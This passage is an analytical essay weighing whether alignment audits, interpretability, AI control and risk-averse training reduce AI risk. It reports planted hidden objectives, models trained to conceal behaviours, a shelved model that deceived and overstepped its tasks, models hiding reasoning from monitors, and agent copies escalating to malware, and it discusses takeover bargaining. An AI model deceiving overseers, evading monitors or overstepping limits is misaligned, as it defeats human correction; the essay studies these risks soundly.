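The people whose cooperation matters most have so far refused to support a slowdown. President Trump rejected one on the grounds that whoever wins at AI wins, and China dismissed Amodei's September proposal as Cold War thinking (Alberto Romero, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). For now, a funder who backs pacing is mostly backing the chance of a partial slowdown. She might do better to fund work that makes a wider agreement possible, such as ways to check whether a rival is keeping to the rules. That work would also be useful without a slowdown, and would not in itself cause anyone to fall behind in AI.

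Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* sets out what supporters of pacing have to show: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that slowing down is a good response. Anthropic is running a small test of the last point by postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moving dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If outside evaluators find the next Claude clearly better aligned and Anthropic has kept its position, the case for one company slowing down on its own will be stronger. If rivals have pulled ahead and the model is no safer, funders should put more weight on the danger that careful companies will fall behind.

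## Does auditing models through interpretability keep its value?

To tell whether Anthropic's next model is better aligned, outside evaluators need to find out what it is disposed to do. An alignment audit is a search for hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies in a model, usually before its release. Auditors talk to the model, watch it work, and use interpretability to examine its internal workings. The information they produce has value only if it changes a decision, such as whether a company releases the model. If the company would do the same thing whatever the auditors found, the audit is worth nothing to a funder who cares about outcomes, however averse to risk she is.

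### From activations to a finding

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which changes them. Researchers call the numbers at any point activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them, but working out what they mean is hard. The simplest method is the linear probe, as Astral Codex Ten explains in *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Researchers record activations while the model processes text about cats in many contexts, and average them. The average gives a direction, and new activations that point the same way suggest that the text is about cats again. A sparse autoencoder does something similar for many concepts at once. It is a second network that learns to split activations into separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. An activation oracle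 is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a model trained to express scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up, and not to admit it. The auditor, itself an AI agent, had a tool that recorded the model's activations on 50 general questions and listed the strongest features. Some of these concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor questioned the model about AI policy until its answers showed a selective bias against regulating AI. The auditor identified the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the features, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

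A feature that represents AI regulation is only a clue that a model is biased about it, because a model can represent the topic without bias. Researchers can get stronger evidence by switching off a neuron, one of the network's basic units, or adding a chosen pattern to the activations, and checking whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

If the evidence supports the suspicion, the developer can withhold the model, restrict its powers, or search the training data for the cause. It can also write a test that measures how often the behaviour occurs and run it on later versions. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that writes such tests. Its tests distinguished models with a given behaviour from models without it 88 percent of the time. Retraining the model is the most tempting repair but also the riskiest, because it may only teach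 the model to hide the problem.

### Searching for planted goals

To test how well audits work, researchers plant a flaw in a model and have other people look for it. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in ways its developers didn't intend, then trained it further to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that searched found the objective.

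Four teams and one model are a small sample, and no team can play the same game twice. Later that year, Anthropic gave the task to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts and often fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. It had developed the agents on the same model it used to test them, so the rates may overstate their ability.

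AuditBench is a much broader test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Their auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It made 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

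The auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised that to 58 percent without interpretability. It has a second AI system write many varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text, outside the chat format in which it learned not to confess. Interpretability tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, the success rate was almost four percentage points lower with interpretability tools than with chat alone.

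Some of the fault lies with the auditor. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have investigated those features, and AI agents have improved a lot since Haiku 4.5, so these figures probably understate what an audit could now achieve. But planted behaviours may leave clearer traces inside a model than accidental flaws do, which would make real models harder to audit than these.

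In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor labelled all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur, because it lost evidence from single conversations when it summarised about 2,100 of them. This audit relied on behaviour, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

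Audits of behaviour may be getting harder. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that accompanies the model), cited in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking internally, auditors who read only what a model writes will catch less, and tools that read activations will become more valuable. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from trying to understand models completely towards work that could be useful within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour during training and finding the causes of incidents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues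 (2025) described a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind.

### How readable is a single neuron?

Single neurons long seemed a poor place to look for concepts. A famous one in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts, with disappointing results. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same model found different features, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection.

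Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence. For example, the cat-and-car neuron turns out to detect a V shape. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

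Other work has reached similar conclusions. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

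Some OpenAI employees called the essay a turning point in the history of science, while several interpretability researchers thought it was fine. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work important but warns against comparing the 90 percent directly with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata interpreted in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023. The fairer comparison is with the roughly 70 percent of neurons interpreted in a random sample of 500 from the same model, a figure reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

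A funder of audits needs to know whether interpretability lowers the chance of missing a dangerous goal, and there is some sign that it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of a model. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan to seize power whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone who had labelled both neurons correctly could still miss the plan. And if even 2 percent of the neurons in a model with millions are unexplained, something could be hidden in those tens of thousands of neurons.

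### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to users. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which neither Jain nor the Wall Street Journal's original report named.

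The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can change a release, even when a company expects to make money from the model. It provides little evidence about interpretability, because OpenAI's reported findings all concern the model's behaviour and interpretability isn't known to have played any part.

The delay was also short. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. The value of holding back its predecessor depends on what OpenAI did in those weeks. It may have removed the causes of the deception, or it may have trained the model until the deception stopped showing up in tests. Rerunning the same tests couldn't distinguish these two cases, so reading the model's internals might add the most here.

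### When a pass does harm

Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden goal, and a flawed model has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster even if the developer releases it cautiously, to few users and with limited powers. Without an audit, the risk of disaster is 2 percent. An audit that misses 40 percent of flawed models, close to the 42 percent that the best tool in AuditBench missed, would reduce the risk to 0.8 percent if the developer repairs every model that fails it and changes nothing else.

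But the developer may release a model more widely or give it more powers because it passed the audit. If that multiplies the danger from a flawed model by 2.5, the risk returns to 2 percent, and any larger multiple makes disaster more likely than it would be without the audit. The break-even multiple is one divided by the miss rate, regardless of the share of flawed models or how dangerous they are to begin with.

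| Audit | Flawed models missed | Largest safe multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, best tool | 42% | 2.4 |
| Anthropic's 2025 agents, pooled | 58% | 1.7 |
| AuditBench, chat alone | 64.5% | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's 2026 audit, automated part alone | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools | 78% | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's 2025 agents, single run | 87% | 1.1 |

These limits are low, since giving a model to twice as many people, or letting it work unsupervised for twice as long, could plausibly double the danger. In one audit a researcher caught all three saboteurs, but three models are too few to be reassuring. An audit that misses 63 percent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The table may be too harsh, though, because success in AuditBench meant naming the planted behaviour, whereas a real developer could stop a release on a strong suspicion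 and could run the auditor many times.

Wider release also has benefits, so the point at which the audit starts to do more harm than good depends on the funder's attitude to risk. In this example, disaster has a value of 0 and a safe, cautious release has a value of 100. Each additional multiple of danger brings enough extra use to add half a point when nothing goes wrong, and a repaired model gets a cautious release. With a miss rate of 40 percent, the audit becomes worse than doing nothing at these multiples.

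| Funder's k | Multiple at which the sign flips |
|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 |
| Every k of 1 or more | 2.5 |

If a pass leads to four times the danger, the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 3.2 percent. A risk-neutral funder still gains 0.16 points, because the extra use slightly outweighs the extra danger, but a funder with a k of 2 loses 1.1 points. If a pass changes nothing, the same audit reduces risk and is worth 1.2 points to the first funder and 2.4 to the second. A funder who dislikes ambiguity has more reason for concern, because nobody knows the miss rate for today's best models. If it could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, then in the worst case the audit raises the chance of disaster once a pass multiplies the danger by more than 1.25.

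The calculation also assumes that the developer acts on every failure. If it repairs only half of the models that fail and releases the rest as planned, the limit drops from 2.5 to 1.75. Competition may push a developer to release its model widely regardless of the audit. Such a developer can't be falsely reassured by a pass, but it may also ignore a failure, which would make the audit worth little.

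A funder can try to improve these conditions by supporting only audits whose developer has said in advance what a failure will stop and how little a pass will permit. A law could require the same of every developer. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a risky model's internal use as well as its release. That would give a failed audit greater consequences. The law would not reduce false reassurance unless regulators also remembered how much a passing audit can miss, and official approval may reassure people more than a company's own.

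### Learning to pass

The miss rate can also rise over time. Suppose 100 models have a dangerous goal and the audit catches 60. The developer retrains those 60 until they pass. If retraining removes the goal in half of them and teaches the other half to hide it, the developer releases 70 of the original 100 with the goal intact. The effective miss rate is then 70 percent instead of 40, and the limit falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. The developer would have no way of noticing, because every model it released had passed the audit.

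AuditBench shows that the second half of this story is possible. Its researchers collected conversations in which a model confessed, rewrote them without the confession and trained on the result. This made the models harder to audit, especially after the stronger version of the training. The researchers intended that effect, so unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, gives a closer example of an honest mistake. Shone and Dunlap examined several unlearning methods and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who checked only whether the model could still answer the questions would have thought the training had worked.

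Using interpretability as a training signal could make this worse. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, warn that training a model against a reading of its internal state may teach it to deceive more effectively. An auditor who relies on the same reading would then no longer be able to trust it. One precaution is to keep some audit tools out of training and use them only for a final check. But that check also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes.

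Advancing AI capabilities is a less certain way that interpretability could do net harm. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* expresses the hope that interpretability will one day let developers steer models to be more performant as well as more reliable, and someone who understands why a model fails at a task is well placed to fix it. Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model's behaviour through its neurons works about as well as using trained methods. This evidence doesn't measure how much interpretability has sped up AI progress. An audit that reports a particular flaw in a particular model is less useful for advancing capabilities than a general method for improving networks, so a funder worried about spillovers has some reason to fund audits rather than basic research.

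### Do other safeguards catch what audits miss?

A missed flaw matters less if another safeguard prevents the harm it would cause. Dung and Mai show that this protection depends heavily on whether safeguards fail together. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still one in ten.

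Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and using weak systems to supervise stronger ones share almost all of their weaknesses. Representation engineering, which finds and alters concepts inside a model, has different ones. For instance, it should keep working when capabilities advance quickly, but a model that becomes deceptive early in training could evade it. Dung and Mai are inconsistent about whether the method fails when models generalise badly from alignment training. Their analysis says it does, but their discussion leaves out this important weakness. Their comparison is also based on reasoning rather than measurement, and it concerns ways of training models, so it applies to audits only indirectly.

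AuditBench's measurements are discouraging. The interpretability tools also failed on the models that best resisted ordinary questioning. On the hardest group of models, the auditor did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone. Different tools suit different behaviours, though, so a model that resists one tool may not resist another. For example, none of the interpretability tools helped to expose a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in up to 15 of 16 attempts.

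In the numerical example, adding a second audit that also misses 40 percent would cut the combined miss rate to 16 percent if the two audits were independent, and raise the limit from 2.5 to 6.25. If both audits missed the same models, the limit would stay at 2.5, and passing the second audit would give the developer no further reason for reassurance. A funder should therefore ask for evidence that a new tool catches models that existing tools miss, which is more informative than a high success rate for the new tool alone.

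### Takeover or misery?

Most audits look for signs that a model is working against its developers, so their clearest benefit is to make an AI takeover less likely. For a funder worried about a long miserable future, this raises the same problem as in the last section, because an audit that only prevents extinction will save some worlds that turn out badly. On Project A's figures, a funder with a k of 2 can accept this only if at most 16 percent of the saved worlds turn out badly.

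None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is cruelty or spite. The closest is secret loyalty to Russia's interests, because a small group could use hidden loyalties to gain control of powerful systems. Finding them would make a lasting oligarchy less likely, as long as the auditors don't answer to the people who planted the loyalty. Another model cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Auditors are right to report this, since a model that secretly acts on its own values is dangerous. But if the developer responded by training out the concern for animals, animals could end up worse off. An audit compares a model with its developer's intentions, which doesn't help if those intentions are bad.

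Interpretability may still find something like malice. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which models trained only to write insecure code began to behave badly in many other areas. Later work traced the change to internal representations of "evil" characters that the models had learned from their original training text. An auditor could look for those representations directly. She could also check for the near misses that worry Tomasik by comparing a model's idea of a good life for others with what people would recognise as one, though that is much harder than finding a known character type.

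Audits could change this result by preventing even a small share of miserable futures. Suppose auditing lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and a tenth of the saved worlds are miserable. The chance of misery then rises by 0.1 points, from 5 percent on Project A's figures. Audits that also prevented one in fifty of the miserable futures would cancel this increase. A programme of such audits would be better than doing nothing at every level of risk aversion, as long as passing an audit didn't create extra danger. Nobody has shown that audits can do this. Researchers could test it by adding cruel, spiteful and slightly distorted goals to a benchmark like AuditBench and measuring how often auditors miss them.

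## Does work that assumes alignment may fail keep its value?

If an audit misses a dangerous goal, something else has to stop the model from acting on it. AI control covers safety measures meant to work even if the model is working against its developers. The host of AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024) explains that alignment tries to ensure that AI systems don't want to take over the world, while control tries to ensure that they couldn't even if they wanted to.

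In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, compare control to ordinary company security. A careful company tries to ensure that a few dishonest employees can't do much damage, which is easier than proving that every employee is honest. Redwood wants AI companies to treat capable models the same way, as possible schemers that hide their goals while working towards power.

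Redwood hopes to use control to make the first very useful models safe enough to help reduce the danger from later ones, for example by speeding up safety research. It doesn't expect control to contain arbitrarily powerful systems. Redwood also counts catching a model misbehaving as a success, because a developer with proof of misalignment is far more likely to shut the model down.

### Is control a kind of insurance?

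In his talk *AI Control*, Shlegeris treats the risk of a disaster caused by scheming as the chance that a model schemes multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does. Alignment lowers the first factor and control lowers the second. If a quarter of models scheme and 40 percent of schemers cause a disaster, the risk is 10 percent, and controls that stop half of those disasters reduce it to 5 percent.

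Work that assumes alignment may fail counts as what Buchak calls existential insurance only for someone who ranks extinction below misery. Control mostly lowers the chance of extinction, because a successful AI takeover could kill everyone. Suppose a programme lowers that chance by one percentage point, and one in twenty of the saved worlds turns out miserable. On Project A's figures, the programme is worth 0.41 to a risk-neutral funder, 0.26 to one with a k of 2 and 0.11 to one with a k of 3. All three approve of it, but the more cautious funders value it less, whereas they should value insurance more.

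Control leaves a model's goals alone, so unlike alignment research, it can't directly cause the near misses that worry Tomasik. It may also prevent some miserable futures, such as ones where an escaped system runs cruel simulations for its own purposes. But a controlled system still works for whoever runs it, so control doesn't reduce the concentration of power and could increase it.

### Would the company have held the model back?

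Controls can increase risk if they persuade a company to use a model it would otherwise not have used. Redwood warns that when a company's tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1 percent, the true figure is probably 5 to 20 percent, because the tests may be flawed. Suppose the same model would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without controls. Controls then lower the overall risk only if the company was fairly likely to use the model anyway.

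| True risk from a scheming model under control | Smallest chance of use without controls at which control lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| 1% (the company's own estimate) | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% |

A risk-neutral funder who also counts the benefits of using the model can accept lower chances than these, but a very cautious one can't.

Mills (2026) reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the companies' most powerful internal models, which have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. The Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use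 only. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company.

The sources are anonymous, but their account fits what the companies have said publicly about their models. It suggests that better controls could change a close decision about whether to release a model publicly, and the objection is strongest in such cases.

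Internal use is different, because companies already depend on models that they haven't released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily in August for coding, agentic work and generating data. The talk *AI Control: Addressing Risks from Agentic Internal Deployments* points out that one misaligned model could make a large part of a company's AI workforce misaligned at once. Since companies will probably use such models with or without good controls, funding controls for internal use is the less risky choice.

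In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit raises the longer-term worry that control could make small disasters less likely but extinction more likely. Kulveit reasons that governments and other institutions already resist takeover by any single agent, so many of the AI systems that control would stop might have failed anyway, after frightening people into action. Preventing those scares could leave society unprepared for a system that can succeed. Redwood answers that catching a model provides a warning without the damage. The warning works only if people outside the company hear about it, so a funder could make disclosure a condition of support.

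### How long can control last?

Control relies on people and on weaker models they trust. Redwood expects control to fail, and tests of it to become unreliable, once the most powerful systems are too far ahead of both. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that people will probably need a mature science of shaping what AI systems want by the time they build full superintelligence. Shlegeris thinks control would still help with "moderately superintelligent" models but admits the term is vague.

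This limit seems to be getting closer. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than humans will be able to trick people, and that many current safety schemes will then stop working.

A time limit makes control less valuable, but not harmful in itself. Control would do harm if a company kept relying on it after it had stopped working. Nobody knows when it will stop working, so an ambiguity-averse funder has good reason to worry about this. The value of control also depends on how people use the time it provides. A funder who supports control but neither alignment research nor a slowdown may only be postponing the disaster.

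### Scheming or bad research?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that control addresses only a small part of the risk. He expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence, not from the first very useful models. Those early models matter mainly because people will ask them how to align their successors, and the answers may be "slop", work that looks fine but is wrong. Nobody can safely test a plan for aligning a superintelligence by building one, so a company could accept a bad plan, build the superintelligence and lose control of it, even if no early model schemed against the company.

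Shlegeris accepts that control has limits but thinks this argument doesn't justify giving it less than about 20 percent of all safety research effort. He thinks preventing early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research is "quite robustly good". He also counts getting useful research out of scheming models among the field's aims. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their main disagreement but hadn't settled it. Wentworth expects scheming in early models to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. The troubles Mills describes favour Shlegeris's view, although they don't show that slop is a smaller danger.

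A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* tried to quantify the argument. They assumed that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving early AI and a 1 percent chance of surviving superintelligence, and that each billion dollars spent on either stage multiplies the odds of surviving it by about 2.7. They concluded that funders should spend billions on both control and alignment.

These assumptions lead to a result closer to Wentworth's view. The first $1 billion would raise the overall chance of survival from 0.90 percent to 0.96 percent if spent on control, or to 2.4 percent if spent on alignment. A funder would do best to put nearly $7 billion into alignment before spending anything on control. The answer would change if control were much cheaper or more neglected, or if superintelligence were less dangerous than the commenter assumed.

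Risk aversion hardly affects this comparison. If both kinds of work save worlds with the same mix of futures, REU ranks small grants to the two kinds of work in the same order at every k. Wentworth's argument is about the size of control's benefit, so it gives a funder reasons to prefer other work but doesn't imply that control is worse than nothing.

Another objection in the same discussion is that control could be harmful. If it lets companies get useful research out of AI, they may use that research to build superintelligence sooner. Shlegeris replies that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he admits that doesn't make it wrong. Another commenter adds that making schemers do honest work speeds up AI progress only if they would otherwise have sabotaged that work. Progress in capabilities is easier to measure than progress in safety, so sabotage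 of safety research may be harder to notice. If so, control would help safety research more than capabilities research, but the commenters didn't agree about which kind a schemer would rather sabotage.

### What if the confined systems have moral status?

One critic in the discussion called large-scale control a potential moral horror, because it could mean surveillance and forced labour for vast numbers of AI systems. A Redwood author sympathised but replied that the techniques Redwood has in mind seem wrong only if it is bad to frustrate an AI's desire to take over.

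That reply is more convincing for a few years of control than for permanent control. If AI systems can suffer and companies run billions of them in bad conditions, the result could be a long, miserable future even if every human lives well. A funder with a k of 2 should reject control if she thinks it has a 20 percent chance of leading to that future, because her limit on Project A's figures is 16 percent.

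Redwood intends control to be used for an early period, which makes this outcome less likely. A funder can ask how a company plans to end the arrangement, and can support research into whether the systems suffer and how to treat them better. None of this would satisfy someone who thinks confining a being with moral status is wrong even if it doesn't suffer, since that objection isn't about the value of outcomes.

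### Paying an AI not to rebel

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest that companies pay AI systems for their work and train them to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. A misaligned system might then cooperate because it prefers a small, fairly reliable payment to a risky rebellion.

Suppose a misaligned AI has an even chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe before it preferred to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill's main example is an AI for which w dollars have a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w). Its utility rises quickly and then levels off just below 1, so the whole universe has a utility of only about 1, and an even chance of getting it has an expected utility of about 0.5.

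The AI may also doubt that people will pay, and the required payment depends heavily on how much it trusts them. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that they will keep a promise to pay x dollars, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). That exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Spread out as a wage, this is around 10 cents a day.

| AI's confidence that people will pay | Payment needed to beat an even chance of takeover |
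|---|---|
| 50% or less | No payment is enough |
| 51% | $393 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 90% | $81 |

Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly in case a company has misjudged the AI and partly because AI systems may be moral patients. A company could also pay an AI to reveal that it is misaligned or to do safety research. But an AI that is almost certain it can take over will rebel unless it is even more certain of being paid, so paying works best with weaker systems.

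The AI's attitude to risk is separate from the funder's. The AI is risk-averse because each extra dollar matters less to it than the last, while the funder's risk aversion concerns how the world turns out, so a risk-neutral funder could support this training and a very cautious one could oppose it.

What the AI is cautious about also matters. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI that was risk-averse about human welfare, and cared about nothing else, might try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a small chance of something worse. The AI would be acting on Pettigrew's argument, but probably not by the peaceful and painless means he describes. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

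### Does the training carry over to high stakes?

A company can't offer an AI enormous stakes during training, so it has to train on small gambles and hope that the AI stays cautious when the stakes are much larger. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this caution carries over in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After training on gambles with prizes of up to $100, the model faced hypothetical choices between a safer "Cooperate" option and a riskier one with an astronomically large prize.

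| Training | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45% |
| Preferring the cautious answer over the risk-neutral one | 46% |
| Copying worked examples of cautious choices | 65% |
| The same, with some exact ties among the options | 67% |

The improvement is large, but updated results put the best two methods at about 70 percent, which is still much too low for a safeguard. An AI with an independent 67 percent chance of cooperating each time it could rebel would have only about a 2 percent chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The model was also answering questions about imaginary prizes, so its answers may be weak evidence of how a capable schemer would act with a real chance to take over.

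Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried training four newer models to match a written description of a cautious character. In the original question format, the two Gemma models learned the character well and the two Qwen models improved much less. When the questions took other forms, the best Qwen versions made the desired choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, versus 46 to 57 percent with earlier training methods. On the Gemma models, the earlier methods did at least as well. One Gemma model became too cautious, refusing gambles it should have taken, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. A funder should count these side effects as possible backfires until someone tests their effects in more capable systems.

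Current frontier models are already slightly risk-averse, according to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026). Claude Opus 5 gives up about 5 percent of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15 percent at $10 million. Thornley and MacAskill have much stronger risk aversion in mind. Their example AI would take a guaranteed $70 over an even chance of $10 million. If an AI that gives up 15 percent of expected value for certainty had an even chance of taking over, it would cooperate only if guaranteed more than 40 percent of the universe.

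### What if the AI is only waiting?

Greenblatt's main criticism, in the discussion of *Risk Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, resembles Kulveit's objection to control. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover while it is still weak, fail, and give people strong evidence of the danger, whereas a cautious one might do nothing until it was almost sure to win. Thornley replies that people could get the evidence by making deals with AIs. For example, anyone with access to a model could give it money, tell it to donate to a certain charity, and see whether it spent the money on something else. Greenblatt thinks people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from deals.

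As a rough example, suppose a risk-neutral AI makes an early takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, and a failure alarms people enough to cut the later risk of takeover from 30 to 15 percent. The total risk is then 23.5 percent. A cautious AI makes no early attempt, so deals would have to cut the later risk by more than a fifth to do better. If the early attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success, deals would have to cut the later risk almost in half. Losing the warning from a failed attempt therefore does the most harm when the AI is weak, which is also when it is most likely to accept a deal.

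Greenblatt also doubts that the caution would survive in a badly misaligned system. He expects companies to retrain models until they stop taking deals, which might only select for worse motives. He would still prefer risk-averse AI systems to risk-neutral ones if companies could choose. Thornley isn't sure that the training would work on superintelligent systems but thinks the chance is high enough to make it worth pursuing. Both treat the training as a fallback in case alignment fails.

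If this training works, it mostly makes extinction less likely and futures in which people stay in charge more likely. It could also make a miserable future less likely, if paying AI systems leads companies to treat them better. But it doesn't ensure that the people in charge are decent. Once a payment exceeds about $500, increasing it hardly matters to the example AI, which cares almost entirely about whether it will be paid. That protects a company from outsiders who promise the AI extravagant sums, but it would equally help a small group that already controlled the AI and had a record of paying. Thornley and MacAskill themselves compare the payments to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals.

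## Does research on cooperation between AI systems keep its value?

Auditing and control guard against an AI system that works against the people running it. But a system that faithfully serves those people can still do enormous damage if it comes into conflict with a system that serves someone else. Cooperative AI research tries to make such conflicts rarer and less destructive.

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how easily a conflict between AI systems can start. Researchers told three copies of Claude to convert the same software project to three different programming languages. *When AI Agents Clash* reports that the researchers didn't warn the copies about one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recounts that the copies tried to shut each other down and escalated to self-replicating malware. The copies were identical, and each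 was trying to follow its instructions.

### Why conflict can be worse than extinction

Most disasters are side effects, but a threatener chooses an outcome because the other side hates it. If an AI system acts for people who care about suffering, the most effective threat against it may be to create huge numbers of minds in agony. The threatener would rather not do this, since carrying out the threat uses resources and brings no direct benefit. But a threatener who never follows through loses credibility, so the outcome may happen even though neither side wanted it. Alignment doesn't remove this danger and may even increase it, because nobody could use suffering to threaten a system that cares only about paperclips.

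The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, says in its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* that its research is mainly about reducing conflict involving powerful AI systems. On Project A's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from the long miserable future to the mediocre one is worth 1.1 to a risk-neutral funder, 2.1 to one with a k of 2 and 2.9 to one with a k of 3. Preventing the worst conflicts therefore gains value as k rises, unlike the control programme in the last section, and is existential insurance even for someone who ranks misery below extinction.

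### Why would capable systems fight?

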